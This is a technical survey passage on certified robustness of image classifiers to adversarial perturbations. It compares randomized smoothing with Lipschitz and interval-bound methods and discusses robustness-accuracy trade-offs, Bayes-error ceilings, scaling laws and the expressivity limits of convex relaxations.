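On ImageNet at radius 1, Carlini and colleagues' 2022 smoothed classifier beats LipNeXt, which is four years newer, by 36 percentage points in clean accuracy and 32 in certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifier and the largest LipNeXt network have almost the same clean accuracy, but the smoothed classifier has 65.5% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, while LipNeXt has 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.42. Pretraining on extra photographs may explain part of the smoothed classifier's lead.

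LipNeXt's certificate is also deterministic, at least in exact arithmetic, while each smoothing certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of overstating the radius. Hu and colleagues consider this chance of error unacceptable for security-critical uses, and add that lowering it would take far more samples. Their claim about samples seems too strong to me. The cap on the certified radius depends on α^(1/N), where α is the allowed chance of error and N is the number of samples, so cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many samples for the same cap. However, no number of samples can reduce the chance of error to zero.

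### The cost of voting

Predicting a label without certifying a radius usually takes about 100 runs of the network, and a certificate takes 10,000 to 100,000. A Lipschitz network gives both in one run. Lei and colleagues timed several methods on one graphics processor, using 10,000 noisy copies of one ImageNet picture. Carlini and colleagues' method took 3 minutes 52 seconds. DensePure, which uses several denoising steps and repeated votes for each noisy copy, took 52 minutes. Lei and colleagues' smaller network took 6 seconds, or 53 seconds for 100,000 copies. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the copies are independent and can run in parallel. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

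*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces the noisy runs with a calculation. Its method, LBS, runs the network once on the clean picture and computes how the network's internal features would respond to a tiny change. Treating that response as linear gives an approximate normal distribution for the class scores under noise. LBS converts this into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities, and draws the votes from it. Certification time fell from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds per picture on ImageNet and from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, it fell from 691 to 1.4 seconds for a small network.

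The guarantee that Lin and colleagues call formal rests on approximations. Its 99.9% confidence bound covers random variation in the draws from the Dirichlet distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. Their theorem bounds the error of the final conversion only when the scores vary little, and only up to a constant that they do not calculate. The certificate does not account for that error or for error from the linear approximation, which is doubtful for noise as large as σ = 0.5.

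Their own results suggest that LBS's errors are large. They took a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise and applied both methods at σ = 0.5. With 100,000 real votes, the network was correct and certifiable at radius 0 on 8.4% of the pictures. LBS reported 85.4%, so on most pictures it put the winning class above one half when the real votes did not. At radius 0.5, the real votes gave 0.8% and LBS gave 81.1%. Carlini and colleagues note that ordinary networks often have almost no accuracy left under attacks of that size, so the 81.1% cannot describe the network without smoothing either. LBS may be useful as a quick estimate, but its figures are not certified accuracy in the sense used for the other methods.

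*Accelerated Smoothing* (2024), an earlier shortcut, has a similar fault. It trains a second network to predict the votes, and it overestimated the radius on 19% to 23% of test pictures, by 27% to 37% on average.

A valid certificate can still take much less time to compute than the standard one. Voráček's 2024 method still counts the network's real votes, but its statistical test lets sampling stop early. In Lin and colleagues' tests with noise-trained networks, it took 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.8 for standard smoothing, and 24.9 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 123.5. Its certified accuracy stayed within about 0.6 points of standard smoothing at every radius.

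### Per-pixel changes and large images

Gaussian smoothing gives an ℓ2 guarantee. For a given ℓ2 radius, the per-pixel (ℓ∞) guarantee it implies shrinks as images grow. If an image has d colour values and an attacker may shift each by up to ε, the total change can have an ℓ2 length of up to ε√d. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For R = 0.64, that is 2.9/255 on a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 values) and 0.4/255 on a 224×224 ImageNet image (150,528 values). A guarantee at 8/255 on the ImageNet image would need an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, the noise level σ would have to be about 3.2, more than three times the full range of a colour value.

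Other kinds of noise do not remove the problem. Blum and colleagues proved in 2020 that any noise distribution that guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of ε for every possible network must add noise of the order of ε√d to nearly every colour value. Kumar and colleagues proved that year that, for a broad family of distributions with independent noise in each value, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d at a fixed noise level, a rate Gaussian noise already achieves.

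Randomized smoothing lowers accuracy even on small images. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 certificate with radius 1.75 is just large enough to cover every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255. The best network at that radius in the 2024 comparison by Sun and colleagues has 42.0% clean accuracy and 23.1% certified accuracy. AD-CERT, which is trained with interval bounds for ℓ∞ changes of this size, has 53.69% clean accuracy and 35.84% certified accuracy.

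These theorems apply to guarantees that use only the votes and must hold for any network. They don't rule out proofs that also use knowledge of the particular network, as interval and Lipschitz methods do, and they don't limit ℓ2 guarantees in the same way. Higher resolution may also help offset the loss. Cohen and colleagues observe that larger versions of a picture can tolerate more noise before their content disappears. For example, averaging each 4×4 block of a 224×224 picture gives a 56×56 picture with a quarter of the noise. The larger picture can therefore tolerate four times as much noise as the smaller one, which gives it four times the ℓ2 radius. But √d is also four times larger, so the per-pixel guarantee stays the same. The limit is therefore most severe when the class depends on fine detail that averaging would remove.

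## Would any robust classifier lose accuracy, even without a proof?

Adversarially trained networks have no proof of robustness, but they also label fewer ordinary pictures correctly than ordinary networks do. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, the most robust one has 95.76% clean accuracy, 3.7 points below the record. This loss is unavoidable only if the classes overlap, meaning that allowed perturbations can turn pictures of two different classes into the same picture, so no classifier could be right about both. If the classes don't overlap, a better-trained network could in principle recover the whole loss.

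### A task in which robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task with a provable conflict. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two kinds of features:

- one strong feature, x₁, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise;
- d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

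A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of many predicts it well. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. If p = 0.95, a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time.

Now let an attacker shift every feature by up to ε = 2η, or 0.06. The attacker can move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, so that their average almost always has the wrong sign. The strong feature barely changes, because its values are +1 and −1. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, against this attacker,

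if clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most δp/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95 and δ = 1%, the limit is 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 19%.

An input with x₁ = +1 and weak features that point to −1 could be a clean input with label −1 and a misleading x₁, or an attacked input with label +1 and a correct x₁. The classifier can't tell these apart, so it must get one of them wrong. Clean inputs with a misleading x₁ make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be wrong on at most a fifth of them, so it can be right on at most a fifth of the attacked inputs with a correct x₁. Inputs with a correct x₁ make up 95% of the data, so that fifth is 19% of all attacked inputs.

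The limit on robust accuracy rises quickly as clean accuracy falls. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can reach up to 76% robust accuracy, and the classifier that uses only x₁ gets 95% on both. Robustness therefore lowers clean accuracy by about 5 points in this task, and more training data would not reduce that loss.

Real pictures contain weak features of this kind. On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while a robust one ignored them. Prach and Lampert's experiment likewise showed that faint detail in CIFAR-10 pictures is very informative. Neither result shows that a robust classifier must lose that accuracy, since other features might supply the same information.

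### Classes in standard datasets lie far apart

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes. The table uses a scale on which colour values run from 0 to 1. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains a subset of ImageNet's classes.

| Measurement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Restricted ImageNet |
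| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual radius | 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.005 |
| Smallest distance within the training set | 0.737 | 0.212 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Smallest distance from a test picture to a training picture | 0.812 | 0.220 | 0.110 | 0.224 |

Yang and colleagues first removed a handful of pictures from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet that were very noisy or were duplicates with conflicting labels. In all four datasets, both distances are more than twice the usual perturbation radius, so an attacker can't make two pictures of different classes identical, even by perturbing both.

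Yang and colleagues also proved that such a gap is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. If pictures of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can give any input the class of the nearest possible picture. A clean picture of a cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from every other class. A perturbation smaller than r leaves it less than r from the cats and more than r from every other class, so the label stays the same. This rule has 100% clean accuracy and 100% robust accuracy.

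Tsipras and colleagues' task has no such gap, because normal distributions overlap and x₁ is sometimes misleading. Their bound also requires a perturbation as large as the distance between a weak feature's two means, but the usual radii for real images are a small fraction of the distance between classes. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent in image classification.

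These measurements cover finite collections, and a larger collection would probably contain closer pairs. The ℓ∞ distance can also be large between nearly identical pictures. Two CIFAR-10 pictures are 0.212 apart if one colour value differs by that much, even if the other 3,071 match. Still, if close pairs are too rare to appear among 60,000 pictures, they can't explain a loss of several points on the test set.

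### Why a classifier that exists can be hard to learn

The perfect rule requires the distance to every picture that could belong to a class, but a network is trained on only some of those pictures. A new picture of a cat may be closer to a training picture of a dog than to any training picture of a cat.

Yang and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 that labelled 93.45% of the training pictures correctly under attack, but only 43.51% of the test pictures. On clean pictures, its accuracy fell from 99.84% in training to 83.51% in testing, while an ordinary network's fell only from 100% to 93.81%. The robust network was evidently large enough to fit the training pictures robustly, and it lost accuracy because it generalised poorly to new ones.

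Theory gives a reason to expect robust classifiers to lose accuracy. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues described a linear task in which robustness to ℓ∞ changes requires more training examples than accuracy alone. If a classifier adds up 10,000 features and each weight is slightly wrong, the errors mostly cancel on ordinary inputs, and their total is typically about 100 times a single error. But an attacker can choose the direction of every change so that all 10,000 errors add up. Robustness therefore requires much more precise weights, which take more data to learn.

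One experiment by Tsipras and colleagues seems to point the other way. With very few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy on MNIST, but as the training set grew, the benefit shrank and then became a loss. Perhaps ordinary training learns to use weak features sooner, and robust training needs far more data to catch up. The results at 8/255 support this explanation, because the networks that lost the least accuracy were trained on hundreds of millions of generated images.

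Better regularisation also helps. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. On SVHN, this raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. Ordinary networks had 95.85% clean accuracy without dropout and 96.66% with it, so the loss in clean accuracy from using TRADES shrank from 4.0 to 2.6 points.

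Robust classifiers also seem to need larger networks. The next table compares two network sizes on MNIST at ε = 0.1, using Yang and colleagues' results for the strongest setting of TRADES.

| Network | Ordinary training, clean | TRADES, clean | TRADES, under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller | 99.20% | 97.54% | 93.68% |
| Larger | 99.51% | 99.59% | 98.73% |

The smaller network is adequate for ordinary classification but loses 1.7 points of accuracy when trained for robustness, while the larger one loses none. MNIST is an easy task, and the smaller network loses less with other TRADES settings, but the comparison shows that a loss can look fundamental when the network is just too small. Larger networks also generally have higher accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, according to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025).

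Enough data and a large enough network may not be sufficient to find a classifier that is both robust and accurate. Yang and colleagues cite an example by Bubeck and colleagues in which finding one takes far more computation than finding a classifier that is only accurate.

### Do ambiguous labels set a ceiling?

Some inputs do not determine their label. For example, a blurred photograph that looks like a cat may show the back of a dog. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve given this ambiguity. Zhang and Sun (2024) argue in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* that robustness makes the ambiguity worse and so limits certified accuracy.

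A robust classifier has to give every point within ε of a picture the same label as the picture. Zhang and Sun model this by spreading each label evenly over those points. Labels from different classes may then fall on the same point, where a classifier can't match both. They prove that this spreading never lowers the Bayes error. On one artificial two-dimensional dataset, it raised the error from 5.39% to 9.66% at ε = 0.15. To get an upper bound on robust accuracy, they also exclude inputs so close to a class boundary that a perturbation could move them across it.

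For CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 2/255, they compute a ceiling of 67.49%, which is meant to hold for every classifier, whatever its training or proof method. The best certified result they cite is 62.84%, from 2023, so the ceiling appeared to explain why progress had slowed.

The number is doubtful. Nobody knows the true distribution of CIFAR-10 pictures, so Zhang and Sun approximate it with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each known picture and adds up the bumps. This works well in two dimensions, but in 3,072 dimensions, with 6,000 pictures per class, nearly all of the space between the pictures is empty, so the estimated overlap probably depends more on the width of the bumps than on the pictures.

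Their estimates look too high even without any perturbation. Using a separate method, they put the ordinary Bayes error of CIFAR-10 and of a dataset of clothing pictures between 3.1% and 5.2%, but the best ordinary network's predictions differ from the labels on only 0.5% of CIFAR-10's test images.

The formula for the ceiling also seems to count the perturbation twice, because it measures robustness on the blurred distribution, whose pictures have already moved by up to ε. For example, if two classes are separated by a gap of 2.5ε, the nearest-class rule of Yang and colleagues is perfectly robust, but the formula gives a ceiling below 100%.

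Certified results have also passed the ceiling, the first of them five years before Zhang and Sun published it. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) combines adversarial training with randomized smoothing and reports 68.2% certified accuracy at ℓ∞ 2/255, with 86.2% clean accuracy. The certificate is for an ℓ2 radius of 0.435, just large enough to cover every ℓ∞ change of 2/255. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) reports 70.7% certified accuracy at the slightly larger ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with 91.2% clean accuracy.

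Neither result alone refutes the ceiling. Smoothing certificates hold only with high probability, the 2019 result is less than a point above the ceiling, and the 2024 result comes from 512 pictures, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points. Networks without proofs provide stronger evidence against the ceiling. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer kept 74.97% accuracy under attack at 8/255, four times the ceiling's radius. If the ceiling is correct, AutoAttack must have missed a successful perturbation on at least 7% of the test pictures.

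Networks trained with interval bounds remain below the ceiling, and the best of them, by Melis and colleagues, certifies 65.08%. Other methods have gone higher, so the training or the proof is more likely to limit these networks than the labels are.

*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) extends the argument to a weaker guarantee, which requires the label to stay the same under most perturbations rather than all. The limit on accuracy is then the same as for full robustness in a much smaller neighbourhood, so ambiguous labels should reduce accuracy less.

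### How far would more data and computation go?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how robustness on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 improves with scale. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated pictures, then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test pictures:

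L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. Bartoldson and colleagues let B and E depend on how closely the generated pictures resemble real ones, because poor pictures limit what a network can learn.

The formula indicated that the previous record network was too large for its training set. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more pictures with the same total computation, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the previous record network, which had 267 million. A larger training run then reached 73.71%, which is still the highest result on RobustBench.

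However, the formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited pictures of perfect quality. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips. The record network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the forecast extrapolates by a factor of almost a billion.

The forecast also assumes the same type of convolutional network and the same training method. A different design can shift the curve. Wu and colleagues' transformer beat the record network by 1.3 points under attack and 2.1 points on clean pictures. The forecast gives good reason to think that scaling up the 2024 approach won't solve the problem, but it doesn't establish a limit on what any classifier could achieve.

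### What people see in attacked pictures

Bartoldson and colleagues wondered whether the plateau came from a fault in the benchmark. An attack on a very robust network has to change the picture visibly to succeed, and the changed picture may no longer match its label. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions of the 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network, then labelled the originals.

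On average, people labelled about 64% of the attacked versions correctly, 25 percentage points less than for the originals. If they got all the other 7,371 attacked pictures right, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau. GPT-4, a language model that can also classify pictures, would score 85.31% under the same assumption.

The team judged 727 of the attacked pictures invalid because too few of the four participants, one of which was GPT-4, could identify the labelled class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. When the team excluded the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate rose from 90.46% to 96.46%.

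Three researchers who work on the subject are a very small sample. The attacks also targeted the network rather than the people, so 90.46% does not measure human robustness. An attacker who could optimise against a person might fool that person more often.

Bartoldson and colleagues' evidence does not establish their conclusion that perfect robustness is impossible. Suppose an attack makes a photograph of a horse look like a cat. The benchmark still counts "horse" as correct, and a classifier could consistently give that answer unless a real photograph of a cat were equally close to the attacked picture. According to Yang and colleagues' distances, CIFAR-10 contains no such photograph. But a classifier that answered "horse" would contradict what people see, so the last 10 points at this radius may not be worth having.

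Current networks are far from that point. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was over 90% confident that it showed a particular class, such as a cat. They repeated this many times and measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. The images the network classifies as cats therefore fill almost the whole space of possible images, and any picture of a dog is likely to have one nearby.

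Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had fewer such directions, but even the most robust had far more than the figure for real photographs. This correlation doesn't prove that reducing the number would make a network robust, but it suggests that most of the remaining errors under attack come from how networks learn their classes.

### Losses at different radii

Robust classifiers lose much more accuracy on some benchmarks than on others. The table gives the average loss in Bunzel's matched comparisons, along with the results of the most robust network for each dataset and radius.

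| Dataset and radius | Average loss of clean accuracy | Most robust network, clean | Most robust network, under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 3.5 points | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 7.6 points | 93.60% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 8.5 points | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 17.5 points | 75.13% | 44.78% |

CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, so each class has a tenth of the examples. The accuracy loss on CIFAR-100 is more than twice as large at the same radius. This fits the view that robust training lacks data, although telling similar classes apart may also depend more on faint detail.

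The losses have also shrunk over time. In 2019, the robust ImageNet networks on the list averaged 25 points below that year's best ordinary network. By 2024 the difference was under 14 points, even though the best ordinary networks had become more accurate.

Any classifier must lose accuracy if the attack radius is large enough. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can exceed 10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The smallest radius at which an attacker can make two training pictures of different classes identical is about 27/255, half the smallest distance that Yang and colleagues measured. At that radius, the loss would start with a single pair of pictures.

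There is no good evidence that the task requires any loss of accuracy at 2/255, or at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Robust networks probably lose accuracy at these radii because they have too little data, are too small and are imperfectly trained. The same causes probably explain the loss of clean accuracy at 8/255, and the shortfall in robust accuracy up to about 90%, above which people no longer agree with the labels. The best certified accuracy at 8/255 is only 41.78%, so overlapping classes and ambiguous labels can explain very little of the shortfall in networks with proofs.

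## Do the proof methods limit what a network can compute?

Overlapping classes and ambiguous labels explain little of the accuracy that certified networks lose at the usual radii. The proof methods might cause the loss, if no network they can certify can compute an accurate classifier. Mathematicians have proved that every relaxation fails to bound some simple functions or networks exactly. They have also proved that if the bounds may be slightly loose, networks that are both accurate and certifiable exist for any task whose classes lie apart. These theorems don't provide a practical way to find such networks.

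### Three points that intervals cannot fully prove

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, studied a dataset with a single input and three points. The points −2 and 2 have the label −1, and the point 0 has the label +1. A network classifies an input by the sign of its output. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust at every radius below 1. One that achieves this is

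f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which equals 1 − |x|. It is positive between −1 and 1 and negative beyond them.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) can prove that the network's output is positive for inputs within r of 0 only when r < ½, although this is true for every r < 1. Each ReLU's output lies in [0, r], and IBP bounds each one separately, so the range it returns, [1 − 2r, 1], includes the case where both equal r. One of them is always 0, so the true outputs lie in [1 − r, 1].

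Mirman and colleagues proved that no ReLU network of any size or shape has interval proofs for these three points at every radius below 1. Such a network would have to be positive just inside −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity its output would be exactly 0 at both. They also proved that if a ReLU network gives the same output at two inputs, there is an interval strictly between those inputs whose IBP bounds include that output. Some interval strictly inside (−1, 1) would therefore have bounds that include 0. But that interval lies within some radius below 1 of the point 0, so its bounds would also have to stay above 0, which is a contradiction.

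The central step of that proof uses the fact that if two pairs of numbers have the same sum, the pair halfway between them has that sum too. IBP always includes the halfway pair, even if the network never produces it.

A second theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and requires the proofs to hold only at one radius α, which can be well below 1. The points are 2, 4, 6, ..., with alternating labels. If the network outputs exactly +1 or −1 at each point, interval proofs are impossible for 2/α + 5 points or more, with 2/α rounded up, which gives 9 points at α = 0.5 and 25 at α = 0.1. Once a ReLU becomes active, it stays active for all inputs further in the same direction. A function that alternates between rising and falling therefore has many active ReLUs at one end of the row of points, with slopes that largely cancel. IBP adds the sizes of those slopes, so its bounds there are too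 wide.

### Provable networks exist if the bounds may be slightly loose

An earlier theorem seems to contradict this. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved that for any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any error δ > 0, there is a ReLU network n such that, for every box B in the region,

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n♯(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ].

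Here l and u are the smallest and largest values of f on B, and n♯(B) is the interval IBP computes for the network. When B is a single point, this means n is within δ of f.

The allowance of δ removes the contradiction. On [−r, r], the smallest value of 1 − |x| is 1 − r, so a network with δ below 1 − r has a proof at radius r. Every radius below 1 has such a network, but no single network works for all of them. For the three points, one hidden layer is enough:

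f(x) = 1 − c · ReLU(x − r) − c · ReLU(−x − r).

Within r of 0, both ReLUs are inactive and IBP returns exactly 1. Around −2 and 2, its bounds are negative if the slope c is greater than 1/(2 − 2r). So c must exceed 5 at r = 0.9 and 50 at r = 0.99, and no slope is steep enough at r = 1.

Mirman and colleagues present their result as an explanation for the low accuracy of certified networks. That seems too strong, because the usual benchmarks don't require proofs up to the halfway point between classes. On CIFAR-10, half the distance between the closest training pictures of different classes is about 27/255, more than three times the common radius of 8/255. The three-point theorem therefore does not apply, and the second theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer.

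Whether a proof succeeds also depends on how the network computes its function. Baader, Mirman and Vechev describe a ramp that falls from 1 to 0 as x rises from 0 to 1. The networks 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) both compute it. For x in [0, 2], IBP returns [−1, 2] for the first network and [0, 1], the exact range, for the second.

The harder problem is finding a provable network of reasonable size. Baader, Mirman and Vechev cut the function into thin horizontal slices and build each slice from small bumps on a grid. They clip each slice at its full height, so IBP's errors cannot spread beyond it. This grid is too large for pictures. Splitting the range of each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 colour values in two already gives 2³⁰⁷² cells, about 10⁹²⁵. Much smaller networks may exist, but the theorem does not establish how large they must be or how hard they are to train.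 *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) shows that no efficient method can construct such networks for every function, whatever way of computing bounds one uses.

*Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that the exactness problem disappears on real computers, which round numbers. For any function with rounded inputs and outputs, some network computes it with IBP bounds that are exact on every box of inputs between −1 and 1. So every robust classifier has an equally accurate counterpart that IBP can prove robust. The three-point argument fails here because it relies on continuity. A computer can represent only finitely many numbers, so the output can jump from positive at one number to negative at the next without being 0. This is also an existence result, so it doesn't make such networks easier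 to train.

### Do tighter relaxations help?

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, asked which piecewise linear functions have a network for which a convex relaxation gives exact bounds on every box. One relaxation they studied was the triangle relaxation, which encloses each unstable ReLU in the smallest possible triangle and is the tightest convex relaxation that handles ReLUs one at a time. Multi-neuron relaxations treat several ReLUs together. The table shows whether exact bounds are possible for every function of each kind.

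| Relaxation | One input, always rising or always falling | One input, convex | One input, any piecewise linear | Two inputs, max(x, y) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | yes | no | no | no |
| CROWN | yes | yes | open in 2023 | no |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open in 2023 | no |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes | yes |

For functions of one input, tighter relaxations clearly help, and they can also be exact for more of the networks that compute the same function. For a convex function with many bends, CROWN is exact for only one network of a certain simple form, while the triangle relaxation is exact for exponentially many.

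No relaxation that handles ReLUs separately can bound the maximum of two numbers exactly. A network can compute the maximum of x and y as y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y lie between 0 and 1, then x − y lies in [−1, 1], and the triangle relaxation allows the ReLU to be as large as (x − y + 1)/2. The upper bound on the sum is therefore (x + y + 1)/2, which is 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1.

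A more elaborate network cannot avoid this. Any finite ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so somewhere on the line x = y there is a small region in which ReLUs switch only across that line. Baader, Müller and colleagues show that in this region, even a deep network's bounds are no tighter than those of a network with one ReLU.

However, a certificate needs only a positive lower bound on the margin, not exact bounds. The 2019 approximation theorem also covers these tighter relaxations, so for any δ > 0 there are networks that compute the maximum to within δ and have bounds within δ of the exact ones.

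A multi-neuron relaxation can use the fact that ReLU(x − y) is never more than 1 − y here, which gives the exact upper bound of 1. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that such relaxations are not exact for all networks. In their example, the first part of a network can output the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never (1, 1). The second part computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for every pair that can occur and 0 at (1, 1). A convex set that contains two points also contains the point halfway between them, so the relaxation has to include (1, 1), and its lower bound is no higher than 0. Multiplying the output by a large enough constant makes the error arbitrarily large.

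Treating several layers together does not solve the problem in general. Mao, Zhang and Vechev proved that a relaxation spanning any fixed share of a network's layers, even 99%, is inexact for some networks. Only a relaxation that covers the whole network at once is always exact, and computing it is as hard as exact verification.

They also proved that every piecewise linear function can be computed by some network that a multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly, and they contrast this with the failure of single-neuron relaxations. The comparison is uneven, because their theorem concerns one chosen input region, while the 2023 result required exact bounds on every box. On a single region, even IBP can be exact. For example, when x and y are between 0 and 1, the network 1 − ReLU(1 − y − ReLU(x − y)) computes their maximum, and IBP bounds it by exactly [0, 1]. This works because the network clips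 its output at the true limits, which its builder must already know.

Multi-neuron relaxations may have a more practical benefit in branch and bound, which splits a verification problem into smaller ones. Mao, Zhang and Vechev showed that the tightest layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation never needs more subproblems in the worst case than a single-neuron one, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer, but each subproblem takes much more computation. Mao and colleagues also suggest training with multi-neuron relaxations but have not tested this. Jovanović and colleagues found that tighter relaxations are often harder to train with.

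### What Lipschitz networks can approximate

A Lipschitz network can't compute functions that change faster than its limit allows. The more important limitation is that some early designs also couldn't approximate every function within the limit. One example is |x|, which never changes faster than x does. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*, cite a proof that ReLU networks cannot approximate |x| under a common weight limit, which requires the absolute values of the weights into each neuron to add up to at most 1. The obvious construction, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), breaks this limit because it needs two weights of 1 into the same neuron, and halving them gives only |x|/2.

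Anil, Lucas and Grosse replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts the values of neurons in small groups. Sorting x and −x gives |x| and −|x| without any loss of size. They proved that GroupSort networks with this kind of limit can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. The proof uses a general theorem about families of 1-Lipschitz functions. A family can approximate all the others if it meets two conditions:

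- the maximum and minimum of any two of its functions also belong to it;
- for any two inputs, it contains functions that take any two values no further apart than the inputs.

They left open whether the result also holds when the limit on each layer uses Euclidean length, as it does for orthogonal layers.

ReLU can work as well if the layers have the right form. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, studied networks built from residual layers, which subtract a correction from their input:

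x → x − τWᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with τ between 0 and 2/‖W‖².

Such a layer is always 1-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance. With W = (−1, 1)/√2, b = 0 and τ = 2, it turns two numbers into their maximum and minimum, so it can sort like GroupSort. Murari and colleagues proved that these networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output. With suitable linear maps between the layers, a width of d + 3 is enough for d inputs, or 3,075 neurons per layer for a CIFAR-10 picture, though the number of layers has no limit.

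A classifier with ten classes usually has ten outputs. Murari and colleagues extended their approximation result to networks with several outputs, but those networks may not be 1-Lipschitz, so they don't come with a certificate.

Using a separate single-output network for each class avoids this. Yang and colleagues' rule, which picks the class of the nearest picture, fits this design if each class's score is minus the Euclidean distance from the input to the nearest picture in that class. Every score is then 1-Lipschitz, so moving the input by a distance ε changes each score by at most ε. If the classes are at least 2r apart, the correct class leads by at least 2r on a clean picture, and the label is safe at every radius below r. If the networks approximate these scores to within δ, the label is safe at every radius below r − δ. The Lipschitz limit therefore doesn't require any loss of accuracy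 when the classes are separated, although the networks might have to be enormous.

The limit does restrict the choice of architecture. Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention, the main component of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant, because the weights the layer applies to its input depend on that input. Researchers have designed Lipschitz versions, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. This may be a handicap, since a vision transformer holds the CIFAR-10 record for accuracy measured under attack rather than proven.

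### Does the difficulty of verification lower accuracy?

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks, meaning deciding whether a counterexample exists, is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. The usual proof translates logic puzzles into networks, with one neuron for each true-or-false variable. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

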